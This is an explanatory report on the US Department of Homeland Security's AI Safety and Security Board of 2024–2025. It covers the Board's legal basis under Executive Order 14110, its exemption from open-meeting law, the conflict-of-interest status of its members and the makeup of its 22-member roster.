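# The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024–2025

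## What was the board, and why did Homeland Security have one?

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, the systems that provide services such as power, water and banking. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the Board and its 22 members on 26 April 2024. The Board's one known product is a set of voluntary guidelines, the "Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure" (the Framework), which DHS published on 14 November 2024 after consulting the members. The acting secretary dismissed the members on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. DHS then abolished the Board, with effect from 7 March, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025).

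### Critical infrastructure and the department responsible for it

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would seriously weaken security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition remains law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains, and presidents and agencies have based their policies on it ever since.

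The government sorts this infrastructure into 16 sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, lists them in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare and public health, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transportation, and water and wastewater. Airlines, oil companies, cloud-computing firms and city governments all fall within these sectors, which partly explains why leaders from all four kinds of organisation sat on the Board.

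Private companies own much of this infrastructure, though the Congressional Research Service notes that nobody has ever established the 85 per cent share that policy documents often cite. Private ownership matters because a failure seldom harms only the owner. In January 2019 a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily halted production.

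Congress created DHS in 2002 by merging nearly three dozen agencies and other bodies, mainly to prevent terrorism. Its infrastructure work later expanded to cover storms, accidents and cyberattacks, and in 2018 Congress set up CISA to lead that work. DHS can compel companies to do some things. In 2022, for example, Congress told CISA to write rules that would require many infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. But DHS mostly works through voluntary partnerships, in which it shares information and offers help while the owners decide what to spend on security. A board full of chief executives suited DHS because the department relies largely on persuasion.

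An advisory committee is a group of people, mostly from outside government, whom an agency brings together to study a subject and make recommendations, which officials are free to ignore. Congress requires some of these committees by law, such as a DHS board on school safety that it mandated in 2022 (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). No statute required the AI board. Its legal basis was a president's order and the Secretary's general power to set up committees. DHS described the board's duties as "solely advisory in nature" in the founding notice, *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024).

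### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its legal authority comes from powers the Constitution or a statute gives the president, and a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with this one.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reflects those limits. It says cabinet secretaries "shall" carry out their tasks, usually by a deadline, while independent regulatory agencies, over which a president has less control, are only "encouraged" to act. Biden needed a statute to impose duties on companies, so he used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require developers of the most powerful AI models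 to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the department set its own threshold, this requirement applied chiefly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The order is 36 pages long and covers subjects including competition, workers' rights, privacy, healthcare and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.3, on infrastructure and cybersecurity, opens with five instructions. First, the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector were to assess the risks of AI there within 90 days and then every year. Second, the Treasury was to report on how banks should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. Third, DHS was to work the government's existing AI risk guidance into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Fourth, the White House was then to coordinate steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory.

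Biden called for the Board in the fifth instruction, section 4.3(a)(v), which is two sentences long and the only one of the five without a deadline. He directed the Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, to establish it as an advisory committee and to include AI experts "from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate". He did not specify any fields within AI or ask for people who run power grids or water systems. He also did not mention civil society, although elsewhere in the order he told agencies to consider the views of civil society and labour unions. Mayorkas therefore had almost complete discretion in choosing members.

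Biden was more specific about the advice he wanted, which was to cover "security, resilience, and incident response related to AI usage in critical infrastructure". It was to go to the Secretary and the government's "critical infrastructure community", a loose term for the companies, officials and researchers who work on protecting these systems.

The Board's remit was thus much narrower than its name, which could suggest a body that examines AI models and judges whether they are safe to release. The order assigned the most similar work to other departments. Commerce was to collect developers' test results and write testing guidelines, and the Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

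DHS stretched the Board's remit a little when it presented the Board to the public. Its announcement, which appears in full in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), added that the members would help the department stay ahead of threats from hostile states. That includes attackers who use AI, whereas Biden's wording refers mainly to AI that infrastructure operators themselves use. Mayorkas went further on a press call that day. When a reporter asked about fake robocalls that had imitated Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, he answered that the incident was the reason the Board was needed, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. Election systems do count as infrastructure, within the government facilities sector, but deceptive phone calls to voters are only loosely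 related to the order's text.

### The department's other AI tasks

The Board was one item in a long list of work that the order gave DHS. The department, in some cases together with others, also had to:

- receive the yearly sector-by-sector assessments of AI risk, and write the safety guidelines for infrastructure owners;
- run a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software;
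- evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend to the president how to regulate or oversee the models concerned;
- develop a way to stress-test the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen;
- ease immigration for AI experts;
- set up a programme against the theft of AI-related intellectual property;
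- lead work with allies on AI-related disruptions to infrastructure across borders.

Some of these tasks concerned public safety more directly than the Board did, and DHS did not do all of them well. For example, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the sector assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It found that DHS's guidance had not led agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how likely one was.

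For the work on weapons, Biden told the Secretary to consult experts on AI and these weapons from the Energy Department, AI laboratories, universities and outside organisations that evaluate models. He therefore did tell DHS to seek out people who study the gravest dangers of AI, but for a separate task, in section 4.4. This is one plausible reason the Board had so few of them, but it cannot be the only one, since section 4.3 did not stop the Secretary from appointing them to the Board as well.

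The dates also show how loosely the Board was tied to the order's other tasks. The weapons evaluation and the infrastructure guidelines were both due 180 days after the order, on 27 April 2024. DHS announced the Board the day before and planned its first meeting for early May, so its members could hardly have shaped either document. Biden wanted agencies to turn the guidelines, rather than anything the Board might write, into binding rules.

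### Three meanings of "AI safety"

People meant different things by "AI safety" in 2024. At least three meanings appear in the order, and members of the Board joined with different ones in mind.

For an engineer at a utility, a safe AI system does its job reliably and is hard to break into. Biden used this sense of safety in section 4.3, where he asked agencies how AI might expose infrastructure to "critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks". If a water company lets software decide how much chlorine to add, for example, a faulty sensor or an intruder who changes the settings could endanger the town. The GAO similarly says that AI could improve the systems that run water and energy supplies, but could also make them easier to attack.

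A system can pass every test of that kind and still treat people unfairly. Financial services are one of the 16 sectors, and a bank's lending model may run without faults while rejecting creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than from others. Protection from discrimination is a separate principle of the order, and in section 7.3 Biden encouraged housing and consumer-finance regulators to have lenders check their models for such bias. In the SecurityInfoWatch reprint, Maya Wiley, who joined the Board as president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, argued for a civil rights perspective on the Board because infrastructure affects whether everyone has "equal access to information, goods, and services".

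Safety can also mean preventing catastrophes that the most capable models could make possible, whoever runs them. The order defines a class of "dual-use foundation models" by their potential to help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks against many targets, or evade human control by deception. In the case of infrastructure, a model might find and exploit unknown software flaws so well that a small group could shut down hundreds of power companies at once, even if none of those companies used AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic and another member, came closest to this sense in the announcement when he recalled his company's support for efforts "to test the safety of frontier AI systems", meaning the most advanced ones.

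These concerns overlap, since a well-defended power company would suffer less from any attacker, but the expertise they require overlaps much less. An engineer who knows how a substation fails may never have tested a model for dangerous capabilities, and the people who run such tests may know little about lending law. Section 4.3(a)(v) refers to security, resilience and incident response, which are engineering terms. A Secretary who read it literally would have looked first for people who build, run and defend infrastructure systems.

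### The threat DHS cited

To show why the Board was necessary, the department cited its *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023), which predates the order. The annual assessment surveys the dangers that DHS analysts expect over the following year. Its chapter on infrastructure reported that malicious cyber actors had "begun testing the capabilities of AI-developed malware" and of AI-assisted programming against targets that included pipelines and railways. The analysts thought these tools could make attacks larger, faster and harder to detect. They added that hostile governments, above all China's, were developing AI that could weaken American cyber defences.

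When DHS announced the Board, it quoted that passage's words about what the tools had "the potential to enable" but left out the statement that attackers had already begun to try them. The Record overstated the analysts' claim, reporting that hostile states were "already deploying" AI tools to threaten infrastructure. The analysts had said only that actors they did not name had tried the tools, and they described no incident in which AI had damaged a pipeline or a railway.

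AI was also a small part of the assessment, which covers terrorism, drugs and the border at far greater length. One sentence mentions that AI in scientific research, especially biotechnology, could lead to new and harmful chemical compounds. The infrastructure chapter covers only hostile people, some of whom use AI, and not AI systems that fail by themselves or escape control. The assessment made a reasonable case for an infrastructure security board, though with little evidence, and it gave the Secretary little reason to think about catastrophic risk from the models themselves.

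### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **26 April 2024:** DHS announces the Board and its 22 members. The formal notice follows on 29 April.
- **Early May 2024:** The date DHS set for the first meeting, with others to follow every quarter.
- **14 November 2024:** DHS publishes the Framework.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. On the same day Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary, ends all memberships of DHS advisory committees in a memo, according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*.
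- **19 February 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14217, which starts a search for advisory committees to close.
- **7 March 2025:** The abolition of the Board and seven other DHS bodies takes effect. DHS publishes the notice on 13 March.

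## What could the board do under the law?

The Board could only advise the Secretary. DHS set its terms in a one-page notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 29 April 2024. In the notice, Mayorkas set the Board apart from most advisory committees in two ways. He exempted it from the law that opens such committees to the public, and he appointed every member to represent an organisation or interest, so federal conflict-of-interest rules did not apply to them.

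### The terms of the notice

DHS cited two legal bases for the Board, Executive Order 14110 and section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Section 871 (6 U.S.C. 451) lets the secretary set up any advisory committees he or she thinks necessary. Mayorkas could therefore have created the same Board without the order, and a later secretary could have kept it after a president revoked the order. The Board's exemption from open-meeting law came from the statute alone, because a president cannot waive an act of Congress by executive order.

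DHS wanted advice that was "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic" on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples of suitable subjects were emerging risks, guidance on reducing threats, and "guardrails" for the companies that own and operate infrastructure. DHS said the Board could go beyond these, so members could have raised other dangers, including those of the most capable models, as long as they tied them to infrastructure.

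The clause on duties is stricter. It limited the Board to "the submission of information, advice, and recommendations to the Secretary". Biden had wanted the advice to also reach the companies and officials who protect infrastructure. Under the notice, it went to Mayorkas, who could pass it on, publish it or ignore it.

DHS gave the Board no authority to investigate an incident, demand documents, test an AI model or write a rule. A member who suspected that a developer's new model could help intruders break into water systems would have had no right to examine the model or to see the safety test results that the Commerce Department was to collect under the same order. The heads of AI companies on the Board knew a good deal about their own models, but the notice did not require them to share it.

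The Board could have up to 35 members besides the Secretary, and DHS announced 22. Even 22 is large for a federal advisory committee. The median in 2020 was 16 members, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) of the Congressional Research Service in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. Members served two-year terms, and the Secretary could reappoint them twice. But they served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", so he could dismiss any of them at any time without giving a reason.

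DHS promised a balanced membership with varied expertise, chosen without regard to political affiliation. It repeated Biden's requirement to include AI experts but reserved no seats for them, and it did not invite applications. McKay writes in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* that Mayorkas picked the members himself.

The Secretary also chaired the Board and chose its vice chair. He had no vote, but this mattered little because a vote could not bind him. One official thus selected the advisers, led their discussions, received their advice and could remove them. DHS included no rules on how many members had to be present, how they would reach decisions or whether a minority could publish a dissent.

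Under section 871, a committee ends two years after its creation unless the Secretary extends it in writing. Each extension can last up to two years, and there is no limit on the number of extensions. Without one, the Board would have lapsed in spring 2026.

### The exemption from FACA

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after finding that advisory committees had multiplied and that the public could see little of what they did. The Senate committee that reported the bill warned that, without public scrutiny, private interests could sway officials against the public interest. The law's default, in the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), is that "each advisory committee meeting shall be open to the public."

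Stuessy and Marchsteiner describe what this involves in practice. An agency with a FACA committee must:

- file a charter that defines the committee's mission, with copies to Congress and the Library of Congress;
- announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead, with a summary of the agenda;
- let any member of the public submit a written statement;
- keep minutes that list who attended and what they discussed, with copies of every document the committee received;
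- make the committee's records available to the public, and send any report to the Library of Congress;
- choose members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

In 2020 the GAO found that some committees had failed to meet the rules on minutes. The balance requirement is looser for a committee that a president has ordered. The General Services Administration, which oversees FACA across the government, requires a written plan for achieving balance only when an agency creates a committee at its own discretion, and recommends one for all others.

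Mayorkas's exemption removed all of these duties. Section 871 instead required only that DHS publish a Federal Register notice about the board "identifying its purpose and membership". In the notice, DHS described the kinds of people who would serve but did not name them, although it had released their names to the press three days earlier. DHS could still publish agendas and minutes, and its promise of balance still stood, but its own Office of Partnership and Engagement would judge whether it had kept that promise.

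DHS gave one reason for the exemption, "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". This reason has some merit, since a power company that describes a weakness in its control software would not want attackers to read the minutes, and officials might want to discuss threats they could not mention in public.

The reason applies much less well to the advice the Board was meant to give. In the announcement that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, DHS said the Board would advise infrastructure companies, other businesses and "the broader public" as well as the Secretary. Advice for an audience that wide cannot be secret. DHS also did not require members to hold a security clearance in the notice, and it would have needed that requirement if it had planned to show them classified intelligence.

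FACA already allows a committee to discuss secrets while working toward a public recommendation. An agency may close all or part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, for example, and the National Institutes of Health routinely closes meetings at which reviewers discuss confidential grant applications. The president can also waive advance notice for national security reasons. The sensitivity of the subject therefore justified closing some of the Board's sessions, but it does not explain why DHS needed an exemption from the rules on charters and balanced membership, or from the duty to keep minutes of sessions that involved no secrets.

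### Representatives and special government employees

The exemption from FACA did not by itself free the members from conflict-of-interest law. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989) traces the rules for advisers to three separate bodies of law, on committees, conflicts of interest and federal personnel. Congress wrote none of them specifically to address advisers' conflicts. How the conflict rules apply to an adviser depends on the capacity in which the adviser serves.

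A special government employee is an outside expert who works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, with or without pay. The government wants this person's own judgement, free of conflicts, so it treats him or her as an employee under ethics law. A representative member speaks for a company, a union, an industry or some other group with a stake in the subject. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that agencies expect representatives to be biased towards the groups they speak for and do not review them for conflicts of interest. DHS stated that the Board would consist of "Representative Members only" and that none would serve as special government employees.

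Representative status was a natural choice for the head of an airline or an oil company, but less so for a university computer scientist, because it is hard to say whose interests such a person would represent. According to later updates to GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), the Office of Government Ethics, which interprets these rules, told agencies in 2004 not to appoint people as representatives purely for their expertise, since the other category exists for experts. Yet DHS promised "AI experts" in the same notice that made every member a representative, and McKay reports that Mayorkas stressed the members' expertise when he presented them.

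The ethics office also acknowledged that some agencies might be labeling members as representatives mainly to spare them from filing financial disclosures, and it called that improper. DHS did not explain why it chose the label, and there is no evidence that it did so for this reason.

### An example: a cloud executive advises on cloud companies

In a hypothetical case, the Board is deciding whether to recommend that cloud companies verify the identity of every customer who rents a large amount of computing power. The checks would make it harder for criminals to train or run AI models anonymously, but they would cost the companies money and might drive away customers. One Board member is the chief executive of a cloud company and owns shares in it.

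If she were a special government employee, she would have had to file a financial report with DHS. Section 208 of the federal criminal code would also have barred her from working on any particular matter that affected her own finances or those of her outside employer. A recommendation aimed at one industry can fall under that ban.

An exception lets special government employees on FACA committees discuss a matter if it affects their employer only as one member of a class, such as all cloud companies, according to ethics guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services. The exception would probably not have helped her, because it does not cover an adviser's shares in her employer and the Board was exempt from FACA.

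She would then have to stay out of the discussion unless Mayorkas certified in writing that the government's need for her services outweighed the conflict. Congress expressly made such waivers available to special government employees on DHS committees exempt from FACA. It would have had no reason to do so if that exemption also lifted the conflict-of-interest rules.

None of this applies to her as a representative. She files no disclosure, needs no waiver, and may argue and vote against the identity checks because they would hurt her company. Her job on the Board is to present the company's view. The remaining safeguards are that other members may disagree with her and that the Secretary can discount her advice or dismiss her.

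The GAO had identified this gap twenty years earlier and recommended that representatives at least receive ethics training and answer a question about personal interests, such as investments or patents, that might cast doubt on their advice. A cloud executive, for example, speaks openly for her company but might also hold a large private stake in a firm that sells identity checks. The recommendation was never carried out. The Office of Government Ethics replied that it had no authority over people who are not government employees, and the General Services Administration deferred to that office.

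### Comparison with the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), an advisory body DHS created in 2022, handled conflicts differently. It investigated major cyber incidents and recommended ways to prevent similar ones. It too was exempt from FACA. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) gives the terms for CSRB members.

| | AI Safety and Security Board | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
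| Task | Advise on AI in critical infrastructure | Review major cyber incidents |
| Status of private-sector members | Representatives | Special government employees |
| Whose views they gave | Those of an organisation or interest | Their own |
| Financial disclosure | None | Extensive |
| Conflicts of interest | No recusal rule | Career DHS ethics lawyers decided on recusals |
| Security clearance | No stated requirement | Members had to be able to obtain one |
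| Power to compel evidence | None | None |
| Power to make rules | None | None |

In early 2024 the CSRB was examining how intruders had broken into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. Members who worked for Microsoft or a competitor could expect to be excluded from that review if the ethics lawyers found a conflict of interest. The cloud executive in the example above could have led the discussion on the AI board but would have had to leave the room at the CSRB.

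The CSRB also shows that a body can investigate without the power to issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. People from about 100 companies and other organisations cooperated with its first two reviews. DHS could have given the AI board a similar task, such as reviewing the first serious AI failure at a utility, and relied on voluntary cooperation, but it chose a body that would only give advice.

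The Biden administration wanted Congress to give the CSRB a limited subpoena power. The proposal would have let only the federal members vote to use it, which suggests officials were wary of letting executives on the board demand evidence from other companies.

### Arguments for and against the design

The best argument for closed meetings is that members would speak more candidly. DHS meant the Board to be a forum for infrastructure companies and AI developers to share information about security risks, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*. A chief executive is more likely to admit that an AI system nearly caused a blackout if journalists and competitors cannot read about it afterwards. Closing individual meetings under FACA would have given some of this protection, but executives would have had to trust DHS to complete the paperwork correctly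 each time.

Representative status probably also made it easier to recruit senior people. The head of a large company may be willing to attend four meetings a year but not to disclose personal finances and sit out the discussions that concern the company most. The CSRB found private-sector experts who accepted such terms, but it wanted specialists to examine evidence, whereas Mayorkas wanted people who could commit whole companies to a course of action.

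Speed also mattered because Biden had asked for advice on responding to incidents. If an AI failure shut down a port, a FACA committee could normally meet only after 15 days' notice. The rules allow shorter notice in exceptional circumstances if the agency publishes its reasons before the meeting.

The objection to this arrangement is that it combined secrecy with self-interest. When representatives sit on an ordinary FACA committee, the public can watch a company argue for lighter duties and judge the argument with that interest in mind. The CSRB worked in private, but its members had to disclose their finances and step aside when they had a conflict. Mayorkas gave up both protections for the AI board. Outsiders could not learn from any required record whether a recommendation on cloud companies came from those companies, or what stronger version the members had rejected.

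No company had to follow the Board's advice, which limited the harm that executives could do by advising in private. But regulators can turn advice into binding rules. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, a fraud in which criminals take over a victim's phone number, and its chairwoman said it was acting on a recommendation from the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). If a regulator had done the same with the AI board's advice, companies would have helped write their own obligations in private. Mayorkas could have reduced that risk without losing the executives by closing only the sensitive sessions and publishing minutes of the rest.

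## Who sat on the board, and who was left out?

Company heads held 13 of the Board's 22 seats, and ten of them ran technology companies. The other nine members were three public officials and six people from civil rights groups, other non-profits, a think tank and a university. Mayorkas said he wanted people who together represented every part of the system that puts AI into infrastructure. He chose to leave out social media companies, so Meta, then the best-known American developer of open AI models, had no seat.

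### The 22 members

The positions below come from the DHS announcement that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted.

| Type | Member | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI (developer of ChatGPT) |
| | Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder, Anthropic (AI developer) |
| | Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia (AI chips) |
| | Arvind Krishna | Chief executive, IBM (business computing) |
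| | Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft (software and cloud computing) |
| | Shantanu Narayen | Chief executive, Adobe (design software) |
| | Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Alphabet (owner of Google) |
| | Chuck Robbins | Chief executive, Cisco (networking equipment); chair, Business Roundtable |
| | Adam Selipsky | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services (cloud computing) |
| | Lisa Su | Chief executive, Advanced Micro Devices (chips) |
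| Other companies (3) | Ed Bastian | Chief executive, Delta Air Lines |
| | Vicki Hollub | Chief executive, Occidental Petroleum |
| | Kathy Warden | Chief executive, Northrop Grumman (weapons and aerospace) |
| Public officials (3) | Bruce Harrell | Mayor of Seattle; chair of the technology committee, US Conference of Mayors |
| | Wes Moore | Governor of Maryland |
| | Arati Prabhakar | Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
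| Civil society, think tanks and universities (6) | Rumman Chowdhury | Chief executive, Humane Intelligence (a non-profit that tests AI systems) |
| | Alexandra Reeve Givens | Chief executive, Center for Democracy and Technology (digital rights) |
| | Damon Hewitt | Executive director, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
| | Fei-Fei Li | Co-director, Stanford Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Institute |
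| | Nicol Turner Lee | Director, Center for Technology Innovation, Brookings Institution (a think tank) |
| | Maya Wiley | Chief executive, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |

Thirteen of the Board's 22 members, or 59 per cent, headed companies. Three others were officials, and the remaining six were neither. Sixteen members held the title of chief executive, but three of them, Chowdhury, Givens and Wiley, led non-profits.

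The number of members who ran critical infrastructure depends on the definition. Information technology is one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so all 13 company heads qualify under its definition. Only Bastian and Hollub clearly qualify in the everyday sense, which covers things like pipelines and airports. Warden is a less clear case because her company belongs to the defence industrial base, a sector that mainly supplies the armed forces.

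Prabhakar was the only federal official on the board apart from Mayorkas. Moore and Harrell are Democrats, and Prabhakar worked for a Democratic president, so no Republican official had a seat.

### Civil rights leaders and AI researchers

The Board had two civil rights leaders in the strict sense, Hewitt and Wiley, who ran civil rights organisations. Mayorkas told reporters that the members included leaders in "the civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy communities". This wider category adds Givens, whose organisation campaigns for privacy and free expression online, for a total of three. The Record listed Chowdhury with Wiley under "civil rights leaders and academics". Including people who study whether algorithms treat groups fairly would add both Chowdhury and Turner Lee, for a total of five.

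Mayorkas thought civil rights and civil liberties were central to the Board's work. In May 2024, the day after its first meeting, he told a security conference in San Francisco that the members had presented these as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

Far fewer members had done technical research on AI. Li is a computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped make modern image recognition possible. Amodei ran research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Chowdhury, a data scientist with a doctorate in political science, had led a team at Twitter that studied the harms of the company's algorithms. Turner Lee is a sociologist who writes about technology and inequality. Krishna, Su and Prabhakar hold doctorates in engineering or physics, but none made a career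 in AI research.

Biden had asked for AI experts from the private sector, academia and government. Li was the only member whose listed position was at a university. Prabhakar, who oversaw AI policy at the White House, came closest to being a government expert. Mayorkas could say he had met the requirement, but only barely for academia and government.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which circulated in May 2023, is a rough test of which board members had publicly warned of catastrophic risk. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale AI risks, confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

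Altman and Amodei both signed. The Center listed Amodei under "AI scientists" and Altman under "other notable figures". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, also signed, but their companies' seats on the Board went to their superiors, Nadella and Pichai. CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon was on the list of signatories when it came out.

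Whether someone signed is weak evidence of their views. A person could take these dangers seriously and still decline to sign, perhaps because the comparison with nuclear war seemed exaggerated. Signing also did not commit anyone to a particular policy. Altman and Amodei joined the Board as representatives of their companies, which would have to bear the cost of any strict safety rules.

### How Mayorkas explained his choices

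Mayorkas explained some of his choices to reporters on the day of the announcement. According to ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he said it was "very important to bring key developers of this extraordinarily powerful tool" onto the Board, citing their experience and their power over how AI would develop. He also said Moore and Harrell were "already ahead of the curve" in thinking about AI's uses and risks, the Associated Press reported in a story Newsday carried.

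Mayorkas also defended his choice of OpenAI chief Altman against criticism, saying he had "no hesitation" about it, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. OpenAI's directors had fired and then reinstated Altman the previous November.

He gave his fullest explanation more than six months later, when DHS published the Framework. He had looked for leaders in their fields who "collectively would represent each integral part of the ecosystem" that puts AI into critical infrastructure, he said at a briefing covered in Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*. He then named five parts:

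- providers of cloud computing and computing hardware, such as Amazon Web Services and Nvidia;
- developers of AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic;
- owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as Delta;
- civil society;
- the public sector.

The Framework assigns responsibilities to these same five groups. In April, Mayorkas had described the membership differently, as technology companies, infrastructure organisations, academia, government, and the civil rights and privacy communities. Academia is not a separate category in the later version, since the Framework counts universities as civil society. Mayorkas may have had the five groups in mind from the start, and the Framework may have grown out of them. He may equally have changed his description to match a document the Board had just helped to write.

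The principle requires somebody from each part but doesn't specify how many. The ten technology executives covered the first two parts, and some of their companies, such as Microsoft and Google, belonged to both. Infrastructure operators, who were supposed to use the Board's advice, had three seats outside the technology industry. A Board with three technology executives and ten operators from outside the industry would have satisfied the principle equally well.

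Mayorkas wanted the heads of organisations on the Board because he expected members to follow its guidance themselves and persuade others in their fields to adopt it. He also valued the mix of members. Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024) quotes him as saying it was "exceedingly rare to have leading AI developers engaged directly with civil society" on the main disputes about AI. This was something of an exaggeration, since Wiley and Chowdhury had joined Altman, Nadella, Pichai and other executives at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. But the forum was a single day's discussion, whereas the Board was to meet every quarter and agree on recommendations.

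### Social media companies and open models

The Associated Press immediately noted that Meta, the owner of Facebook, and X, formerly Twitter, were missing from the board. When FedScoop asked about social media companies, Mayorkas called their business "a discrete line of endeavor" and said he did not feel it was "within the center of what we are focused upon". FedScoop added that social media is not technically one of the 16 sectors.

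This is a reasonable ground for leaving out a company that only runs a social network, since a board on power, water and transport has little need for advice on moderating posts. But Mayorkas did not apply the distinction strictly. Alphabet owns YouTube and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. On the same press call, he also linked the Board to fake robocalls aimed at voters, a problem much closer to social media than to power grids. Wiley, in her statement for the announcement, named the spread of bias and hate speech online among the threats she hoped to discuss.

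Meta was also one of the leading American AI developers. It had released Llama 3, its latest language models, eight days before DHS announced the Board. Elon Musk, who owned X, also ran an AI developer, xAI. If Mayorkas wanted "key developers" of AI, Meta had a strong claim to a seat, whatever its other business was. He told FedScoop why he did not want a social network on the Board, but not why he passed over Meta's AI work.

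Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a blunter account on X on 28 April, in reply to a post by the head of the AI search company Perplexity: "We were snubbed." Benzinga (2024) reported the remark but confused the Board with the AI Safety Institute, a separate body at the Commerce Department. The remark confirms that Meta felt slighted, but it is not evidence of why DHS left the company out.

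Other critics made the argument about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers pay for access. A water company can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to a supplier, but the developer cannot withdraw the model if criminals use it.

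Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer and security researcher at the software company AppOmni, told ITPro that he saw "a large conflict of interest" on the Board. He argued that closed-model developers could recommend against open models in the name of safety and so weaken their competitors. He still expected the Board to spread useful knowledge about AI and improve cooperation between developers and infrastructure companies.

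A harsher version appeared in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished on its website. The article accepted that DHS should protect infrastructure but treated the Board as an example of large technology companies "feeding an anti-open-source message to defense and national-security agencies". Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that compete with those companies, so it had an interest in the dispute too.

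The complaint is partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies on the Board that did little besides develop AI models, kept their leading models closed, and nobody on the Board came from an organisation known mainly for open models. But several members' companies released open models. Google had published its Gemma models in February 2024, and IBM and Meta had founded an alliance to promote open AI in December 2023. IBM's Krishna, at least, had a commercial reason to defend open models if the subject came up.

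DHS had its own reasons to hear from developers of open models. One of its three trial projects with generative AI in 2024 used an open model to summarise law enforcement reports. The department concluded that open models gave its investigators the flexibility they needed to experiment, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

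### Other absences

When Mayorkas presented the Board, he spoke of all 16 sectors and mentioned financial services and food and agriculture by name, but neither had a member. If each organisation is classified by its main business, the 22 members came from at most five sectors: information technology, transportation, energy, the defence industrial base, and government services and facilities. At least 11 sectors had no leader on the Board, including healthcare, communications, water and nuclear power.

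The count could be more generous, since Seattle owns its electricity and water utilities, which gave Harrell some responsibility for both, and Occidental made chemicals as well as oil. But on any reasonable count, nobody represented banks, hospitals or farms. There was room for them. The notice allowed 35 members, which left Mayorkas 13 unused seats, enough to add one person from each of the 11 sectors.

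His principle offers a partial defence, because it refers to parts of the AI supply chain, not to sectors. Under it, Delta can stand for any operator that buys AI from a supplier and must make it work safely. In his statement for the announcement, Bastian said AI already helped the airline assign crews and predict turbulence. But a hospital that uses AI to read scans, or a small water company with no software engineers, faces different problems.

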